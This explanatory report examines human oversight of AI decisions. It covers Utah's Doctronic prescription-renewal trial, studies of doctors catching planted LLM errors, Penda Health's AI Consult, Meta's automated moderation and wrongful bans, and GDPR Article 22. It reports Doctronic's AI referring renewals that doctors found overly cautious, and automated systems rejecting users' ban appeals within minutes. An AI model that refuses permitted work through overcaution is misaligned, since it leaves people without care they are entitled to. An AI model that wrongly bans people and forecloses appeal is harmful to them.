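Before the trial, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four of them (99.2%). With so few disagreements, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the two sometimes agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis.

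The study was also a poor test of renewals, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether someone's kidneys can still tolerate a drug they have taken for years. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

### Agreement and safety

Doctronic's reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so they could agree with the AI when both were wrong. If a patient didn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and the prescription records didn't show it, both the AI and the doctor could reasonably approve a harmful renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

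In its May memo, the office acknowledged that such gaps matter. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record can also show blood tests, blood pressure, hospital stays and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office considered requiring access to that record. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

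The office reasoned that its drug list already excluded the medicines for which medical records matter most. This is only partly convincing, because the list includes metformin and statins, and the same memo mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in those records.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. One missed drug interaction involving a blood thinner could do more harm than 50 unnecessary referrals. Measuring safety directly would require following patients after their renewals and comparing their hospital admissions and side effects with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, likewise argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently.

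The results will also be less useful if Doctronic changes the system. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals overly cautious. Some of the additional approvals would probably be mistakes, and doctors' agreement with the earlier, more cautious version wouldn't show how many. The office has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

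### The licensing board's request

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, said it had learned of the contract only after the system was in use. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because the doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this check, a patient could spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

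The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was checking every renewal. It also noted that the board's role was advisory and that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

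Because doctors reviewed the renewals in phase one, there was good reason not to stop it, provided the reviews were careful. Those reviews don't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which renewals would go ahead without a doctor's prior approval. The state says Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety, so the two sides disagree largely about what evidence would be enough. They have since set up a joint working group.

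### The harm from missed renewals

Delaying the trial could also harm patients. The office cites an estimate linking failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and has to wait weeks for an appointment may be in more danger than one whose prescription was renewed without a routine check.

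Only some of those deaths could be related to renewals. People also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that figure includes being unable to afford the medicine. Even if the 30% is right, easier renewals could prevent only part of that harm.

The ordinary renewal process is less careful than the board's letter suggests. The office notes that doctors often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from their own records without the prescriber's approval. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might do better than a hurried doctor. But doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, as Mello's commentary points out, and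 automatic renewal could remove that reason to come in.

Three months into the trial, the office had anecdotes about convenience and round-the-clock service but no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, when doctors review less. The office could begin measuring missed doses during phase one, when a doctor still approves each renewal, to find out whether patients benefit before exposing them to more risk.

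## Trials of doctors who check a language model's advice

Researchers can measure how many of an AI system's mistakes doctors catch by giving doctors advice that contains known errors. The agreement rate in Utah's trial can't show this, because nobody knew beforehand which recommendations were wrong.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

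*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses gives a rough estimate of how often they caught the errors. It was 90.5% in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given some flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, it must have been right in about 62% of the flawed ones. But only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other 30% did as well as the doctors given error-free advice, those who consulted ChatGPT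 were right in only about half of the flawed cases.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have been better off without it. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the first group. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes another trial, in which 58 doctors assessed six cases and scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. Doctors who get good advice on half their cases and bad advice on the rest might still do better than doctors who get none.

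The mammogram experiment mentioned earlier measured how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions from a simulated AI product rather than a language model. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups rated about 80% correctly.

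### Drafted replies to patients

Language models also draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor can edit before sending. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots at working clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measurements didn't consistently show time savings. A later analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts may add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

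Doctors who edit drafts often may still miss many of the errors in them. A doctor can shorten a draft, make it friendlier and still leave the wrong dose in it. To measure how many errors doctors catch, researchers need to put known errors into drafts and count how many remain in the messages the doctors send.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports a more encouraging result for medical notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician can compare these notes with their memory of the conversation, while a doctor checking a drafted reply may need to open the patient's file to discover that anything is wrong.

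According to the same review, omissions are hard to spot because the person checking has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, made up more than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models and clinical AI tools on real requests from doctors to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Taking no action could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

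### Warnings, explanations and training

All the doctors in the 2025 Lahore trial had taken the AI course, so training doesn't prevent automation bias, although untrained doctors might have done worse. The researchers then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

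The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be small, or large enough to offset most of the harm found in the first trial. The design also can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the case-by-case rating caused the improvement.

The warnings might be less useful against a model's own mistakes than against errors that researchers insert into otherwise sound advice, which other models may easily spot. Earlier research suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If so, the other models could give a green light to the first model's own error and make the doctor more confident in it.

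*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following the wrong advice.

Another idea is "cognitive forcing", which makes clinicians stop and reconsider before they settle on a diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it did not reduce errors in a 2014 trial of medical students. That trial predates today's language models, so it is only indirect evidence about how doctors would handle the models' advice.

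### Answering before seeing the advice

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI system's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Doctors who start from the model's answer may never consider an alternative, while those who have already chosen an answer can compare it with the model's and have reason to look again if the two differ.

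Doctors who decide before seeing a model's advice can still rely on it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

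The researchers didn't plant errors, so the wrong answers were the model's own. Their published counts allow a breakdown of all 736 decisions:

| Model's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The model was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where the model was right, the doctors finished with a wrong answer 67 times, usually because they kept their own mistaken answer. The model alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors using it. By the earlier error formula, the doctors would have had to catch about 73% of the model's errors to match its accuracy.

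Citations made doctors more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result matters because the ability to show sources is a common selling point for medical AI.

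Changing the order in which the doctor and the model decide cannot fix the 44 decisions in which both were wrong, because neither can correct the other when they fail on the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends that hospitals measure how far the errors of doctors and the model overlap before relying on one to check the other.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with a language model than with conventional resources alone, whether they used the model for a first or second opinion.

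### Model checks at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' decisions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer completes each part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews it in the background. AI Consult then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer can always keep the original decision.

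Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version runs after the officer has entered a decision but before the patient leaves the room.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly given to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits).

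At first, clinicians often ignored the warnings. In the group that saw them, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings but didn't display them. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Most of the reduction in errors came after this change.

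OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped write it and selected the doctors who rated the visits. The raters saw only the records, so a tool that prompted better notes could improve the ratings without improving care. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Raters also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment.

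In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient benefit in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. One of the researchers told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 patients.

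The trial also had an expert panel review 1,000 red warnings and the officers' responses to them. The panel judged 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. So the main problem at Penda was that officers disregarded good advice, rather than following bad advice as the doctors in Lahore did.

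The consequences of these mistakes depend on who decides first. A patient whose Penda officer ignores the model gets the treatment the officer would have chosen anyway, whereas every one of the model's mistakes reaches a patient if the doctor reviewing its decisions stops paying attention. Having the model check the human's decision is therefore safer when people are tired or rushed. It saves little labour, because someone still has to assess every case, so it will appeal less to organisations that adopt AI to avoid that work.

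### Whether a human should have the final word

In several trials, the model alone has done better than doctors who could consult it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did not show that doctors working with a model did better than the model alone.

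In a later study with newer models, Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalists write treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored below the plans of many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used the chatbot exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left out its useful recommendations. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the model's.

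These results undermine the argument that human review makes decisions more accurate, so a human must always have the final word. When the model is better than the doctor on average, the doctor's changes can easily add more errors than they correct.

But the trials don't show that hospitals should let models decide alone. In most of them, the model received a written case in which someone had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. She listened to his chest with a stethoscope, which the model could not do, and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said she would have sent him home without AI Consult's suggestion.

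In the trial of 58 doctors, the model alone did better on average, but doctors working with it did better in about a third of cases. A hospital that could identify those cases in advance would gain more from having doctors review them carefully than from asking doctors to approve everything.

Some reasons for having a doctor make the final decision also do not depend on accuracy. A patient may want someone who can discuss the options, consider their preferences and answer for the result. A doctor can do all this while accepting the model's diagnosis. If a hospital instead gives doctors the final word to protect against errors, it should record the model's recommendation and the doctor's decision separately, then check which was right more often when they differed.

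## Automated content removal and account bans

Social networks carry far too many posts for people to check each one. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from Bluesky, one of the smaller networks, between March and December 2025. Platforms therefore leave most posts to software, and a person may see a case only after the software has removed the post or the whole account.

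### From a written policy to a removed post

Image matching is the simplest method of automated removal. The software turns a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint and blocks uploads with the same or nearly the same fingerprint. It works only for images that somebody has already identified. A classifier, a predictive model trained on posts that people have labelled, can score new material for nudity, threats or abuse. But classifiers have trouble with satire and new slang, and developers usually have to label more examples and retrain them when the rules change.

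Platforms are moving to LLMs, which receive the moderation rules as ordinary text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the phasing out of Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring online language, as part of this shift. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post, sometimes with the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a verdict, its reasoning and a probability that the post breaks the policy.

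The platform decides what happens to a post at each probability. It might remove posts above 0.95, show those between 0.8 and 0.95 to fewer people, send those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. With these settings, reviewers never see a harmless post that the model scores above 0.95. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also used LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when the models rate them as almost certain to break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

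Meta gives users a strike for most violations, and each strike expires after a year. As strikes build up, the user may lose features such as live video or stop appearing in recommendations, and enough strikes lead to a ban. For the worst violations, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta bans the account after a single post.

A rule that bans accounts over a single post can cause many wrongful bans even if errors are rare. Suppose software wrongly labels one harmless post in a million as child exploitation, and 100 million people each post 500 times a year. About 50,000 people would wrongly lose their accounts each year. If a ban required two independent errors against the same person, about a dozen would. As with AI-writing detectors, though, the errors may not be independent.

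### A test on 4,000 Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models could apply Bluesky's policy to real posts with text and images. Two researchers judged all 4,000 posts by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. Bluesky uses a commercial classifier for sexual and graphic material and human moderators for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

The table gives results for 1,000 posts drawn at random, of which the researchers judged 2.7% to break the rules.

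| System | Violations found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system, using a score that combines the two columns. A platform that considers wrongful removal worse than a missed violation could reasonably disagree. Gemini found roughly 18 of the 27 violations but also flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky carried about 3.7 million posts a day, so at the same rate Gemini would flag more than 50,000 harmless posts daily. These estimates are rough because the sample contained only 27 violations.

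The models looked better on another 1,000 posts, which were unlabeled but resembled posts Bluesky had already moderated. About 35% broke the rules. Gemini flagged 87% of those, and 80% of all the posts it flagged did break the rules.

The models flagged roughly half as many random posts when the prompt included the exceptions and scope of each rule, not only a short description of each label. Platforms' policies range from about 3,000 words at Bluesky to more than 26,000 at Meta, but a model may not use all of the policy it is given. When the researchers asked Gemma and another open model, Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions, neither ever cited about 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules.

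Gemma and Qwen usually gave the same answer, but they often differed on whether a post was rude or acceptable. Two of the researchers reviewed those disagreements and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time, so some of the inconsistency comes from the policy. The test also left out video and the surrounding conversation, which could show that an apparent insult was a joke between friends. None of the people who labelled the posts was a professional moderator.

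A model may recognise that a post is unpleasant without applying the rule it was given. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, found that good scores on four standard datasets could hide this failure. The models struggled most when the right answer depended on one aspect of a post rather than on how harmful it was overall. This failure matters for bans because the label a model chooses may determine whether a user receives a strike or loses their account.

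### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram

From mid-2025, large numbers of Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. A petition against the bans had 36,000 signatures that summer and more than 60,000 a year later. Some signatories may have broken the rules and others were never banned, so the petition doesn't measure how many bans were wrongful. However, Meta frequently restored accounts after journalists asked about them.

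Users could usually only guess which post had triggered a ban, because Meta didn't tell them. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* describes a great-grandmother who suspected a photograph with her first great-grandchild, and a restaurant owner who had posted a video of her staff with the words "love these kids". Other users were banned after hackers took over their accounts. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost hers this way over alleged child exploitation material.

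Some users lost more than old photographs. Yassmine Boussihmed, who owns a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost clients along with more than 5,000 followers gained over five years. Duncan Edmonstone, a British man with advanced lung cancer, was cut off from his patient support groups for 12 days. People accused of exploiting children also feared a visit from the police, with some reason, because Meta reports suspected exploitation to a US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

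Meta has never fully explained the bans. In June 2025 it acknowledged a fault that had wrongly banned Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. The following month it announced "aggressive action" on child safety, including the removal of 635,000 accounts. A stricter approach could well have produced more false accusations, but nobody outside Meta can confirm this. Meta also disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025.

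Reports of wrongful bans by Meta do not establish that language models were at fault. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation in which the New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. A spokesman replied that the company's older tools had banned all five. If so, those cases are evidence about the classifiers that LLMs are replacing, and about an appeal process that failed to reverse the bans.

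### Appeals closed within minutes

Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, told CBS News that Meta rejected his appeal within minutes, and he concluded that no person could have reviewed it. He and another banned user then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct customer support, but still got no help, according to CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, and could reach only chatbots. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports, says that Meta closed her case within minutes, barred another appeal and never named the rule she was accused of breaking.

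Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), by contrast, lists the final decision on appeals against account bans among the tasks that people handle. Both descriptions could be true if software rejects most appeals and people decide only the rest, or if a person approves the software's decision in seconds. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many ban appeals a person reviewed and how long each review took.

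Human review did not always catch mistakes. In May 2025 Instagram banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, over alleged child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator rechecked the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rules. In late July Instagram restored the account and apologised, telling Ryan he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

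There are few independent figures on appeals. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents across all platforms in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, it could document a response in only 98, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). The group doesn't know whether a person wrote those responses, and people who got their accounts back quickly were probably less likely to contact it.

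### Meta's plan to replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move more enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in every test. It said people would still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions.

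According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that Meta once sent to people, and the company wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected the shift to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its motive is quality. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions and, like essay-scoring engines, may copy the reviewers' mistakes.

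Meta says its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations. It hasn't published how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Even if the figure is right, a 13% drop in mistakes per decision is modest. If cheaper review led Meta to act on 15% more posts, it would make about as many mistakes as before.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Earlier in the year, the company stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because most posts never face any action, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts is still 100 million. These averages don't show how often Meta bans people by mistake.

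In November 2026, anonymous Meta employees told the Guardian that the company was cutting reviewers too fast. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams" and another who said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone able to help. The employees also said the AI often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English. Meta claims that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, though a system can cover a language and still misjudge posts written in it. The employees gave no error rates.

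### The Oversight Board's first ban case

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, normally can't hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. Meta referred the Board's first case on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (published 4 June 2026). The Board upheld the ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

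Meta also failed to review the threats promptly, and the journalist got a proper review only after complaining to employees she knew. The Board warned that anyone without such connections would have had no recourse. Many wrongly banned users similarly reached a person only through a reporter.

More than 750 people submitted comments, mostly about their own bans, and many said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board stated that an appeal isn't effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The same inputs usually produce the same error, so such an appeal catches almost no mistakes. The Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong, and wants companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation leads to a ban.

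The Board also found Meta's published rules contradictory. A 30-day restriction could follow five strikes according to one page and ten according to another. Instagram users could lose live video and then their account, with no temporary suspension in between. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles and no formal recommendations for Meta to answer.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the European Union

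Users in the European Union have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. When a platform removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule and the available remedies, and disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision.

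The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. The Act sets no minimum time for a review.

A user whose complaint to the platform fails can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, or go straight there without complaining first. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge the user no more than a nominal fee. It can't force the platform to accept its decision, but if the platform refuses to restore an account, the user can still go to court.

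Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta told them it would delete their accounts for fraud and deception, without naming a post, according to Notebookcheck. Accusing them without giving any facts is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. A week after they appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and wrote, "You cannot request another review of this decision." That may be true of Meta's own procedure, but a user in Portugal can still go to an outside body, and the Act requires platforms to tell people so when they reject a complaint.

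The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it preliminarily found Facebook and Instagram in breach, partly because their appeal process didn't let users add explanations or evidence. Eight months later, the Oversight Board addressed the same defect when it called for written reasons.

### What automation spares people

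Moderation can seriously harm moderators. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that former contractors in Kenya have described post-traumatic stress after watching extremely violent and explicit material for $1.50 an hour. According to RTÉ, Meta argues that technology is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. The argument is strong for this work but weaker for the moderators who remain, because if software clears the harmless posts from their queue, a larger share of what they see each hour will be disturbing.

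Automation can also check posts that nobody would otherwise look at. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts with images a minute under the full policy, so about 50 copies running continuously could keep up with the whole network. Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% of content views to 0.07% in six months. It also says one new system stops 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, and that no review team had caught these attempts before.

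Wrongly flagging an account for child sexual exploitation can harm children as well as the person accused. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse in the last quarter of 2025. An abuse investigator testified at a trial in New Mexico that Meta's AI was flooding investigators with false reports and taking time from real cases, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

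The need to act quickly is a good reason to let software hide a post, because a threat or an abusive image can spread within minutes. It is a much weaker reason to let software permanently delete an account, because a platform can stop the harm by suspending the account at once and keep its contents until a person has read the user's explanation.

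## What European and American law requires

European Union law and some American state laws give people rights against automated decisions in areas well beyond social media. Some of these laws apply only if no person had a real part in the decision, while others apply whenever an automated system influenced it. The difference matters most when the named decision-maker does very little, as when a manager glances at 300 low-scored job applications and rejects them all.

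### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Britain inherited this article and has since replaced it with looser rules.

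The exceptions, which Britain used to share, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including the health data in nearly all requests for medical treatment.

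Employers are most likely to rely on the contract exception. In guidelines adopted in 2017, EU data protection regulators accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 300 applications would have a much weaker case, since one person could read them in a few days.

The same guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement, and their test for a reviewer is close to the British regulator's. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

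### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions, much as Workday says of its customers.

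The CJEU held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

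The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

The German court's finding concerned only low scores. A bank might study its high-scoring applicants carefully and still refuse nearly everyone else because of their scores. Many employers use fit scores the same way, interviewing some high scorers and rejecting the other applicants without reading their applications.

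According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how strongly the bank relied on the score. A high rejection rate may not be enough to prove such reliance. Two employers could each reject 294 of 300 low-scored applicants, one because a manager read every application and found that 294 people lacked a required licence, the other without anyone opening the applications. Only the second employer draws strongly on the score. To show this, an applicant would need evidence of how the employer reviewed applications, which the employer holds. The GDPR eases this problem somewhat by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

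The ruling may not make every hiring software company responsible for its scores. SCHUFA produces scores as its own business, but a recruitment vendor might process applications only on an employer's instructions. In that case the employer would normally be responsible for the score as well as the rejection.

### What an explanation must contain

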